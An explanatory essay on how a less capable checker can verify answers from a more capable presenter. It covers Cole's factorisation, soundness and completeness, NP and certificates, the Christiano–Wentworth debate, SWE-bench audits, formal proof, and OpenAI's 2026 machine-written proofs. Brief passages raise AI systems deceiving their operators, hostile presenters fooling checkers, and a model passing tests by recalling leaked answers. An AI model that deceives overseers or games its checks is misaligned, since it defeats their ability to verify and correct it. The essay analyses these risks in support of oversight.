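# Checking a solution from someone cleverer than you, and what the presenter owes the checker

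## What it means to check an answer you could not have found

People often have to accept or reject answers that they could not have worked out themselves. A patient hears a diagnosis, a court hears an engineer explain why a bridge fell, and a programmer receives code from a machine. The problem in each case is how a less capable party can test a more capable party's answer. Philosophers treat this as a question about trusting experts. Computer scientists study it through proofs and the procedures that verify them, and economists and lawyers meet it wherever one side of a bargain knows more than the other.

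Arithmetic supplies an unusually clean case. On 31 October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of 2^67 − 1 to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in New York:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm this. The job takes 108 single-digit products and a good deal of careful adding.

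Finding the factors was much harder. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes working from a table of quadratic remainders, the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by the number being factored. Each one rules out about half of the possible factors, so two dozen would cut sixteen million candidates to one or two. Cole searched the first sixteen million numbers this way and found no factors. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y) and so gives two factors. Each suitable remainder now cut the possible values of x to about a quarter. One surviving series had the form 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and k = 287 gave x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. Their difference and sum are the two factors.

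Nobody needs to follow any of that to check the result. This is fortunate because *How Cole factored 2^67*, a set of draft notes that goes through Cole's paper almost line by line, describes the paper as clear only to readers who already know what he is explaining.

Cole was also not the first to say that the number was composite (not prime). The French friar Marin Mersenne had listed it as prime in 1644, evidently without checking all his cases. Later, as Cole relates, Édouard Lucas announced that he had calculated both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 to be composite. He was right about the first, but 2^89 − 1 is prime. Lucas's method tested whether a number was prime without finding its factors, so readers had no easy way to tell which claim was right short of redoing the calculations. Cole gave the factors of 2^67 − 1, so a sceptic could check his claim by multiplying them with pencil and paper.

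Multiplication proves that the two numbers are factors, but not that they are prime (they are). A listener who also wanted proof of that would have had more work to do. A check always tests an answer against a specification, which is a statement of what the answer is supposed to achieve.

### What is documented and what is legend

The meeting is famous for a scene that may never have happened. Eric Temple Bell, a mathematician and popular historian, wrote in 1951 that Cole went to the board, worked out 2^67 − 1, multiplied the two factors by hand and sat down to vigorous applause without having said a word. Bell also wrote that he asked Cole in 1911 how long the work had taken, and that Cole answered "three years of Sundays". The historian Leo Corry quotes the passage in *Hunting Prime Numbers* but doubts it, because historians tend to distrust Bell's stories and there seems to be no other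 source for the three years. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) still repeats the silent lecture and the Sundays as fact. In the version on Futility Closet (2007), a website of curiosities, the lecture lasts an hour and the audience rises to its feet.

The Society's printed report is drier. Cole (1904), in *The October Meeting of the American Mathematical Society*, gives the date, an attendance of about fifty and the title of the factoring paper, fourth on the list. Corry mistakenly dates the meeting to 31 December. Bell is not among the 39 attending members named in the report. According to an MAA biographical page, he was then a student at Stanford. But he later took his doctorate at Columbia, where Cole was a professor, in 1911–1912, so he could well have asked about the Sundays.

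Cole wrote the report himself, as the Society's secretary, so its omission of any silence or applause means little. He would hardly have recorded his own ovation. Thomas Fiske's omission is a little more telling. He was the Society's president and chaired the meeting for at least part of the day, yet *Frank Nelson Cole* (Fiske, 1927), an obituary, only lists the factoring paper among Cole's publications. But the obituary is short and focuses on Cole's administrative work, so it would be rash to conclude that there was no applause.

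Anyone who doubts the factors can multiply them. Anyone who doubts the applause has to decide how far to trust Bell.

### Two ways of checking

In this report, the presenter is the more capable party, who hands over an answer, and the checker is the less capable party, who must accept or reject it. Computer scientists call them the prover and the verifier. Either may be a person, an institution or a machine, and "capable" refers only to ability on the problem in question.

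A checker can test the answer or the argument directly, as with the multiplication, or check it indirectly by judging the presenter's reliability, as with Bell. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes the same distinction for a layperson faced with disagreeing experts, and he thinks the direct route is extremely unpromising. Experts have a large advantage by definition, so to settle their dispute, a layperson would first need to acquire much of their expertise.

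This is hard to dispute for Levy's own examples, such as whether to get a vaccine booster or to buy a beachfront house despite forecasts of rising seas, but it does not hold for every question. Levy makes an important concession in a footnote: judging between existing answers may take less expertise than producing a new one. Cole's audience, for example, could check his answer without knowing any of his technique.

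A large advantage of direct checking is that the presenter's character doesn't matter. We can check factors by multiplying them, whether they came from Cole or a known fraud. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a short note by a consultant, applies this idea to generative AI and argues that an unreliable generator is tolerable if verifying a solution is far easier than generating one. That is right as long as somebody runs the check and throws out what fails. Many problems have no check this easy, and for those the presenter's reliability matters again.

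### Three gaps between presenter and checker

Levy describes experts as people with far greater capacities than the rest of us, far more evidence, or both, and says that the rest of us lack the time, and often the capacity, to catch up in more than a few fields. Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which set the terms of this debate in philosophy, likewise assumes that time, cost or ability will keep novices from becoming experts before they have to decide. These accounts mix three different gaps, which are worth separating because what closes one may do nothing for the others.

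Most obviously, the checker may lack the skill to follow the reasoning, and even a free month wouldn't help unless they spent it becoming an expert. The presenter can help by breaking the argument into steps the checker can follow, or by attaching a certificate, which is extra material that lets a weaker party confirm the answer. Cole's factors were a certificate for the claim that 2^67 − 1 is composite.

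Sometimes the checker has the skill but not the time. Several of the professors in the room in 1903 could presumably have learned to sift quadratic remainders, but they had their own work to do. Simpler language would not have helped them. Such a checker needs less to check, and one way to reduce the work is a spot check, which tests a randomly chosen part of a claim.

Private information calls for a different remedy, which is access either to the evidence itself or to facts about whether the presenter was in a position to have it. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The witnesses need not be cleverer than the juror, but he can't work out what happened in a street he never saw, however patient he is. He can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how each did in an eyesight test. In another of Goldman's examples, a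 driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of passing vehicles. He has some reason to believe the description until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A clearer or more detailed description would not have helped him.

Real cases usually mix the three. A surgeon who recommends an operation has training that the patient lacks, has spent longer on the question, and has seen the scans. A leaflet in plain English will not help if the patient's main problem is that she can't get a second opinion because she was never given the scans.

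### Completeness and soundness

A check can fail by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. Computer scientists say a check has completeness if it accepts any correct answer that is properly presented, and soundness if it rejects any wrong answer, no matter how the presenter argues for it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker can get completeness by accepting everything or soundness by rejecting everything. Achieving both is difficult, and in practice each is a matter of degree.

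The words "however the presenter dresses it up" matter a great deal. Suppose that a member of Cole's audience, unwilling to do the full multiplication, used the test of casting out nines. He adds the digits of each number, then adds the digits of the result, and repeats this until a single digit remains. Both of Cole's factors reduce to 1, so their product must too, and 2^67 − 1 does. A right answer always passes, so the test has perfect completeness. If Cole had mistakenly written a random number in place of the first factor, the test would have caught the error about eight times in nine.

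Suppose the presenter wants a wrong answer to pass. He swaps two digits and offers 193,770,721 instead of 193,707,721. Swapping digits leaves their sum unchanged, so this false factor always passes. The test is fairly reliable against accidental errors but worthless against a presenter who knows how it works, so a checker has to consider who might have made the errors when judging how good a test is.

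### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a checker accepts an answer. How much more confident should anyone now be that it is right? That depends on three numbers: the prior p, which is the probability that the answer was right before anyone checked it; the rate c at which the checker accepts right answers; and the rate e at which the checker accepts wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

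P(right, given acceptance) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)e)

Suppose a presenter is right 30% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and the checker accepts 270 of those. How far an accepted answer can be trusted then depends on how many of the 700 wrong answers the checker also accepts.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
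|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 80% | 270 | 560 | 33% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

If a checker is 30% confident that an answer is right, and accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, accepting the answer should raise their confidence to 79%. If they accept 80% of wrong answers, it should rise only to 33%, which is barely worth the trouble of checking. At 90%, the verdict carries no information, because the checker accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. They may still feel that the work is going well, because they accept most right answers. At 95%, acceptance is mild evidence against the answer, and their confidence should fall to 29%.

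So acceptance is evidence for an answer only if the checker accepts wrong answers less often than right ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio c/e. In the first row the ratio is 9. Casting out nines has the same ratio against a random slip, because it passes every right answer and one wrong answer in nine, so it would also raise a prior of 30% to 79%. Against the presenter who swaps digits, the ratio is 1 because the test passes the swapped answers too, and acceptance should not change the checker's belief.

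For anyone who intends to rely on accepted answers, improving soundness usually helps more than improving completeness. Starting from the first row, accepting every right answer raises the final figure only from 79% to 81%, while halving the rate at which wrong answers pass, from 10% to 5%, raises it to 89%. Completeness still matters, because a checker who rejects too many right answers wastes what the presenter knows.

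Unfortunately, e is the number that a checker is least likely to know. To the checker, a wrong answer that passed looks the same as a right one. Feeling convinced is no guide either, since a persuasive presenter can produce that feeling for both. The way to learn e is to try the check on answers already known to be wrong, preferably ones that somebody has worked to make convincing.

Three questions follow for both the checker and the presenter. How can a checker test an answer he could not have found, and let through few enough wrong answers for his verdict to be useful? What must the presenter supply to make such a test possible? If no test is feasible or worth the effort, when is it sensible to take the presenter's word?

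## When checking is easier than solving, and when it is not

Cole's listeners had the easier job because multiplying two factors takes far less work than finding them. Many problems share this feature, and computer scientists group them in a class called NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly.

Some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58 and 66 add up to exactly 118, as anyone can check by adding 23, 37 and 58. Finding those three isn't hard either, since six numbers allow only 64 selections. But sixty numbers allow about 1.15 × 10^18, and a computer trying a billion a second would need 36 years to go through them. Cleverer methods take far less time, though nobody knows one that stays fast as the list keeps growing. Checking a proposed selection from the sixty takes at most 59 additions.

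"Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve from scratch this quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem needs no evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no method always finds quickly, though nobody has proved this. If P = NP, then whenever a computer could quickly recognise a solution, it could also quickly find one, though the fixed power could be hopelessly large.

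P ≠ NP compares checking with solving only for problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The NP genie* used the Ark of the Covenant as an example, and a reader, Ernest Davis, objected that the evidence for an NP problem has to be easy to verify. If somebody dug up the real Ark, it's unclear how anyone would confirm what it was.

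Outside mathematics, the difficulty of checking relative to solving varies a lot. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as a puzzle that is slow to solve and trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli takes a second to propose and years to test. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, though engineers need years to build it. A layperson can quickly check whether the photos load, but not whether the site keeps passwords safe.

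### Why "this works" is easier to check than "nothing is wrong"

The definition of NP requires short evidence only for "yes" answers. If no selection from the sixty numbers adds up to the target, a presenter may have no short way to prove it. Most computer scientists believe, again without proof, that for the hardest problems in NP, including this one, some "no" answers have no short evidence. They write this as NP ≠ co-NP.

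The same difficulty affects claims that a solution is the best one. If a haulier says that his route through twenty towns is under 900 kilometres, we can add up the distances, but if he says that it is the shortest, he is making a claim about 6 × 10^16 other routes. Some problems have certificates of optimality, which let a checker confirm such a claim without going through the alternatives, but many have no known certificate.

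"This program has no hidden flaw" is another claim of this kind. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. One input that crashes it proves that it has a flaw, but a thousand inputs that work prove little if an attacker chose where to hide the flaw. The defender has to look everywhere for something the attacker can put all his effort into hiding in one spot. Once somebody finds the flaw, the defender regains the advantage, because confirming a reported flaw is usually easy.

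Checking is easier when the checker can tolerate some mistakes. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), makes this point about certificates for properties of circuits. Settling every case is much harder than being right for just 99% of random circuits. This tolerance helps only if the cases are chosen at random, because a hostile presenter will look for cases in the other 1%.

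### The dispute between Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. In one of his examples, a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could not have had themselves. In others, confirming that general relativity explains the observations is far easier for physicists than inventing the theory, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. Christiano thinks the same is true of philosophy and futurism, but he concedes that the evidence there is less objective.

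In some of his examples, the advantage of checking over solving depends partly on what the presenter supplies. He says software is easier to check than to write if the checker can run it and gets good tests and a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why. He adds that judging a machine-learning paper takes more data than the paper typically contains.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this intuition comes from problems selected for being checkable. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, so checking is impossible in general.

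Wentworth believes the same selection happens in everyday life. People mostly hand over work they can check, so their experience of delegation is a biased sample. He also argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error were punishable by death, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that in that case nobody would be competent to write papers either.

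### Rejecting what you can't confirm

Christiano's main answer to the halting example is that a checker doesn't have to judge every program. A checker who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a checker who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic can ask for a different program. The checker loses some completeness by rejecting right answers that he can't confirm, but remains sound.

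This is already a good reply to the halting example, but the presenter can improve it by attaching a certificate, in this case a proof that the program halts. For a simple loop, the proof might identify a whole number that falls by at least one on every pass and can't go below zero. The checker then only has to confirm that the number behaves this way, and he can reject any program whose proof he can't follow.

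One of Wentworth's readers argued more generally that checking can't be harder than solving if the checker may use any valid method of proof, because the checker can always ignore the evidence and solve the problem himself. That is correct, but it compares the two tasks for the same person or machine, so it doesn't help a checker who couldn't have solved the problem.

How well "ask again" works depends on the presenter. Take the checker from the earlier example, who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a presenter who is right 30% of the time. If each new attempt is independent of the last, the checker will accept an answer after about three attempts on average, and that answer will be right 79% of the time, as before. Asking again therefore takes more time but doesn't make the accepted answer less reliable. But if the presenter has only wrong answers, each attempt is another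 chance for the checker to accept one. After twenty attempts, the chance that the checker has done so is 88%, and it will be higher if the presenter learns from the rejections.

Wentworth objects that a hostile presenter looks for answers that fool the checker, including answers that look obviously fine. Christiano doubts that such tricks survive scrutiny. He looked at entries from a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly not notice any flaws they could not recognise, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack, even if nobody follows her reasoning.

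Christiano's argument is the stronger one for reported flaws, but he assumes that somebody finds the flaw and reports it. Alfred Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone, yet his proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error in 1890.

### Not knowing what to ask

Asking again doesn't help a checker who sees nothing wrong. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, illustrates this with household goods such as his chair, keyboard and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. For example, he has often had a sore neck at a desk and only later worked out that the screen was at an awkward angle. Since buyers don't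 notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

Several readers thought this missed the point. One reader said he could tell that his water bottle was watertight and that his pepper grinder ground pepper without knowing how to make either. Another observed that Christiano claims checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy. A chair with a hidden fault counts against Christiano only if designing a better chair from scratch would be easier than noticing the fault. This seems logically right to me, though a fault the owner misses can still hurt him.

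Wentworth answered that if a product must have some property to be safe and the buyer can't check for it, handing over the work is unsafe even if the buyer can check everything else. His main example is whether an AI system is deceiving its operators. He added that the uncheckable part of a problem tends to become the bottleneck because people can easily outsource the rest.

Wentworth made a similar argument about contractors. A customer who wants an app and receives a large chunk of C code has to find out whether it does what he wants and whether it has security holes. In principle, he could use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. But Wentworth says that writing that specification would take at least as much work as writing the program, and the customer may not know what he wants.

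In the discussion of Wentworth (2023), *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, a reader objected that people routinely outsource mental work successfully, because checking it is often easier than doing it. Wentworth thinks outsourcing usually works for other reasons: the customer could have done the work himself, is buying a standard product that other experts can judge, or only needs to keep up appearances. The reader answered that none of these explains the iPhone, which Tim Cook, then head of Apple, could not have designed alone. Wentworth replied that what matters is whether the person in charge could have done any individual piece of the work, and he guessed that Cook's predecessor, Steve Jobs, basically could.

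Another reader pointed out that anybody can see that an iPhone makes calls and plays music. Apollo 11 was hard to engineer, but it was easy to see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. A customer can pay for a result like that without understanding how experts achieve it. Wentworth largely agreed.

But he expects worse results when a customer who isn't an expert orders something custom-made. His example is his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers. The app was slow and buggy. Another reader noted that the uncle didn't need to know how to code to see that. Wentworth agreed. The difficulty was that his uncle couldn't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one and lacked the resources to make up for it.

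So the uncle's check worked in that he knew the app was bad, but rejecting it did not get him a good one. Asking again is easy for someone who wants another ten-line program, but expensive for a small business that has already paid a developer. Before hiring a developer, the uncle could only have judged candidates by signs such as their reputation, which takes a different skill from judging an app.

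### When the test itself is wrong

Wei points out that preparation can make checking much easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and with enough test cases, a computer can check code in seconds. But a test is only a proxy for the specification, and it may be a poor one. If the test is wrong, a checker can apply it correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems released in 2023, measures whether an AI system can fix real bugs reported in twelve open-source Python projects. Automated tests that the system doesn't see check whether each fix works. To remove unfair problems, OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and in 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

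OpenAI then found that many of the 500 problems were unfair as well. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set.

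| Fault | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three bugs together. The description includes only one, but the tests cover all three, so a system that does exactly what it was asked to do fails.

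These tests lack completeness. They may also reward a model for having seen the answer, since that is the easiest way to guess an unstated requirement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers in training.

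The audit was poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions. It covered only problems that a model often failed, and the model would usually seem to solve a problem whose test accepts any solution.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) as broken. A review by human engineers, five per task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

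This time the reviewers did look for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the set, and the agents in only 4.1%. The pass rate also suggests a problem. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

OpenAI has an interest in how its own models score, so outside confirmation is useful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That is lower than OpenAI's figures, but it appears to leave out tests that were too lenient. All of these audits concern programming tasks with a known human solution, which ought to be among the easier tasks to specify.

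### Plans and arguments without a test

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim than Wentworth. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, he argues that no output people can check would be powerful enough to save the world. A much smarter system considers options that people don't, and the effects of its plans depend on a world that people only partly understand, so they couldn't tell what a plan would do by reading it.

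Christiano called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. The outputs include contributions to alignment research, and he sees no reason why these should be so much harder to check than other research. The argument seems to me strongest for a plan that people must carry out once, in full, with no chance to recover if they were wrong to accept it. It doesn't show that every important output must be like that. For example, a reader may be able to check a mathematical proof line by line even if they could never have come up with it.

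In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties he discusses would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is how science usually works. So he could accept much of what Christiano says about ordinary research, where scientists can try another theory when one fails, and still deny that it applies to the case he fears.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more useful way to classify research in an essay on whether AI could take over alignment research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and is easy to score. What he calls normal science is harder to score, because researchers also have to judge which experiments are worthwhile and what the results mean. He still thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating it, thanks to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof.

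In conceptual research, people can think and argue about an answer but never get to see whether it was right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. He considers the human record in these fields pretty weak, because disagreements are so widespread and persistent. This counts against Christiano's suggestion that checking is meaningfully easier than solving in such fields too. Some alignment research is also conceptual, including work on overall strategy and on threats that nobody can yet test for.

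Carlsmith still thinks that human judgement provides some signal even in philosophy, and that some conceptual questions become testable later, as several ideas about deceptive AI have. He is also asking about research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than the work of the vastly smarter system that worries Yudkowsky.

The argument between Christiano and Wentworth is itself hard to settle. One reader of Wentworth's post found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. The reply was that the matter is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of effort, partly because it would require deep research into many different things.

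## Answers that carry their own check

Cole's factors were a certificate that his audience could check for themselves. Some computer scientists think software should supply such a certificate with every answer.

*Certifying Algorithms*, a long survey by McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer (2011), describes algorithms that output a certificate with each answer. A separate, much simpler program reads the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it correct. The user has to trust the simple program but not the algorithm, which can be secret or full of bugs, because it can't produce a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

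Mehlhorn and Näher had learned the value of this from their own mistake. An early version of a program in LEDA, their library of standard algorithms, wrongly reported that a network could not be drawn without lines crossing. A bare "no" gives the user nothing to check. The later version supplies a plan of the drawing with every "yes", and with every "no" it identifies one of two small patterns inside the network. Mathematicians have proved that these patterns are the only obstacles to drawing a network without crossings.

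### Can two colours do it?

A simpler problem shows how one program can certify both answers. A teacher wants to divide six pupils, A to F, into a red group and a blue group so that no two pupils who quarrel are in the same group. The quarrelling pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A, D–E and E–F. The program answers "yes" and puts A, C and E in red and B, D and F in blue. The teacher checks this by confirming that each of the six pairs has one pupil in each group.

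Then B and F fall out as well. Both are in blue, so the old division fails, but that doesn't prove that every other division fails too. The program can prove it by pointing to a cycle of quarrels:

A–D–E–F–B–A

If A is red, D must be blue, E red, F blue and B red. But B quarrels with A, who is also red. Starting with A in blue fails the same way. Colours have to alternate around a cycle, which is impossible when the number of quarrels in it is odd. The teacher only needs to confirm that the five quarrels are real and that their number is odd.

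The program always finds one certificate or the other. It puts A in red, everyone who quarrels with A in blue, everyone who quarrels with them in red, and so on outwards. If some pupils remain unreached, it starts again with one of them. If no quarrelling pair ends up in the same group, the division is the certificate. If a pair does, as B and F do, the program traces both pupils back along the quarrels through which it reached them until the two trails meet. B is one step from A and F is three. Two pupils of the same colour are either both an even number of steps from the meeting point or both an odd number, so the two trails have an even total length. The quarrel between the two pupils closes the cycle and makes its length odd.

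A dishonest presenter gains nothing here. If he invents a quarrel, the teacher will see that it isn't on her list, and if a division exists, there is no odd cycle for him to find. In the earlier formula, e is zero, so an accepted answer is right however unreliable the presenter is, as long as the teacher checks it correctly.

With three colours, a valid colouring still proves "yes", but nobody knows of any kind of short certificate that works for every "no". Three-colouring is one of the hardest problems in NP, so most computer scientists expect that none exists.

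### Proving that nothing does better

For one large and useful family of problems, a correct claim that a solution is the best one always has a short certificate.

Suppose a workshop makes two kinds of paint. It earns £3 on each litre of the first and £2 on each litre of the second, and wants to know how many litres of each, x and y, to make in an hour. It wants to maximise 3x + 2y, subject to these limits:

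- x + y ≤ 4 (mixing capacity)
- x + 3y ≤ 6 (pigment)
- x ≤ 3 (demand for the first paint)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

A program recommends x = 3 and y = 1, which earns £11. The owner can easily confirm that this plan is possible, since 3 + 1 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 is within the limit on demand. These checks don't show whether another plan could earn more.

The program can settle this by telling her to double the first constraint and add the third:

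2x + 2y ≤ 8

x ≤ 3

3x + 2y ≤ 11

The left side of the last line is the profit. Every permitted plan obeys the first and third constraints, so no permitted plan earns more than £11. The certificate is the list of multipliers: 2 for the first constraint, 0 for the second and 1 for the third. The owner doesn't need to know how the program found the multipliers or how many plans it considered.

Poorly chosen multipliers can't mislead her, as long as none is negative (multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it). Tripling the first constraint gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and since y can't be negative, the profit can't exceed £12. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out a plan that earns £11.50. No valid choice can give a bound below £11, because the recommended plan earns exactly that. More than one choice may give a bound of £11. For example, two-thirds of the second constraint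 plus seven-thirds of the third also gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a linear program, and companies solve very large ones to schedule aircraft and run refineries. A theorem called strong duality guarantees that whenever a linear program has a best value, some set of multipliers proves that value is the best. Standard solving methods produce the multipliers along the way, so supplying them takes the presenter almost no extra work.

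The guarantee fails if the answer has to be in whole numbers. The largest whole number x with 2x ≤ 3 is 1, but multiplying the constraint by a half proves only that x ≤ 1.5. Here the checker can round down to 1. For a problem like the haulier's shortest route through twenty towns, closing the gap between the proven bound and the true answer can take many extra steps, and in the worst known cases the certificate becomes too long to be useful.

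### Formal proof and the Kepler conjecture

Most mathematical claims fit neither pattern. The general certificate for a mathematical claim is a proof, but an ordinary proof leaves out whatever the author expects an expert to fill in, so a reader may need to know almost as much as the author to check it.

A formal proof spells out the definitions, the statement and every step in an artificial language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows by fixed rules. One such rule allows B to follow from A and "if A then B". The part of the program that enforces the rules, called the kernel, is small enough for people to inspect. The rest of the software helps to find the steps and doesn't need to be reliable, because the kernel will reject any bad step. A certifying algorithm likewise separates finding an answer from checking it.

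The best-known case concerns Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills about 74% of space. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof was roughly 300 pages long and relied on about three gigabytes of computer code and data.

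The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. An editor wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

These referees were skilled but lacked time, so a clearer explanation would have helped only a little. In 2003 Hales instead started Flyspeck, a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof. While it was under way, Hales and several colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, none of them fatal. Flyspeck finished in August 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors described it in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). They relied mainly on HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is a few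 hundred lines of code.

Flyspeck also used the paint-shop trick to prove the bounds it needed on tens of thousands of linear programs. The team found the multipliers with an ordinary solver and verified the resulting bounds in HOL Light, so nobody had to trust the solver.

A reader who wants to know what the project proved can look at a statement a few lines long. In ordinary notation, it asserts that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of ball centres within distance r of the origin is at most

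πr³/√18 + cr²

For large r, the second term is negligible compared with the first. Dividing the first by r³ gives π/√18, or about 0.74, the density of the grocer's pyramid. Checking that this is what Kepler meant takes some mathematics, but far less than the twelve referees needed.

### The machine-written proofs of 2026

Flyspeck took more than eleven years, and for a long time the time required was the main objection to formal proof. By 2026 AI systems could do much of the work. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on open problems in a 249-page document, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary by the company noze. People prepared the manuscripts with the help of the AI model that had found the arguments. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model then formalised all ten in Lean, a programming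 language that is also a proof assistant.

The next release was far bigger and less completely checked. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), they fall into 372 families of related results, where some manuscripts derive consequences of a main result or give another proof of it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some of the unformalised results could have problems.

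OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science counts another 14 that OpenAI revised to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure reflects only the faults people have found so far.

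Outside mathematicians have mostly said what they expect of the collection as a whole, which falls short of confirming the results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly worried about those without a Lean check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

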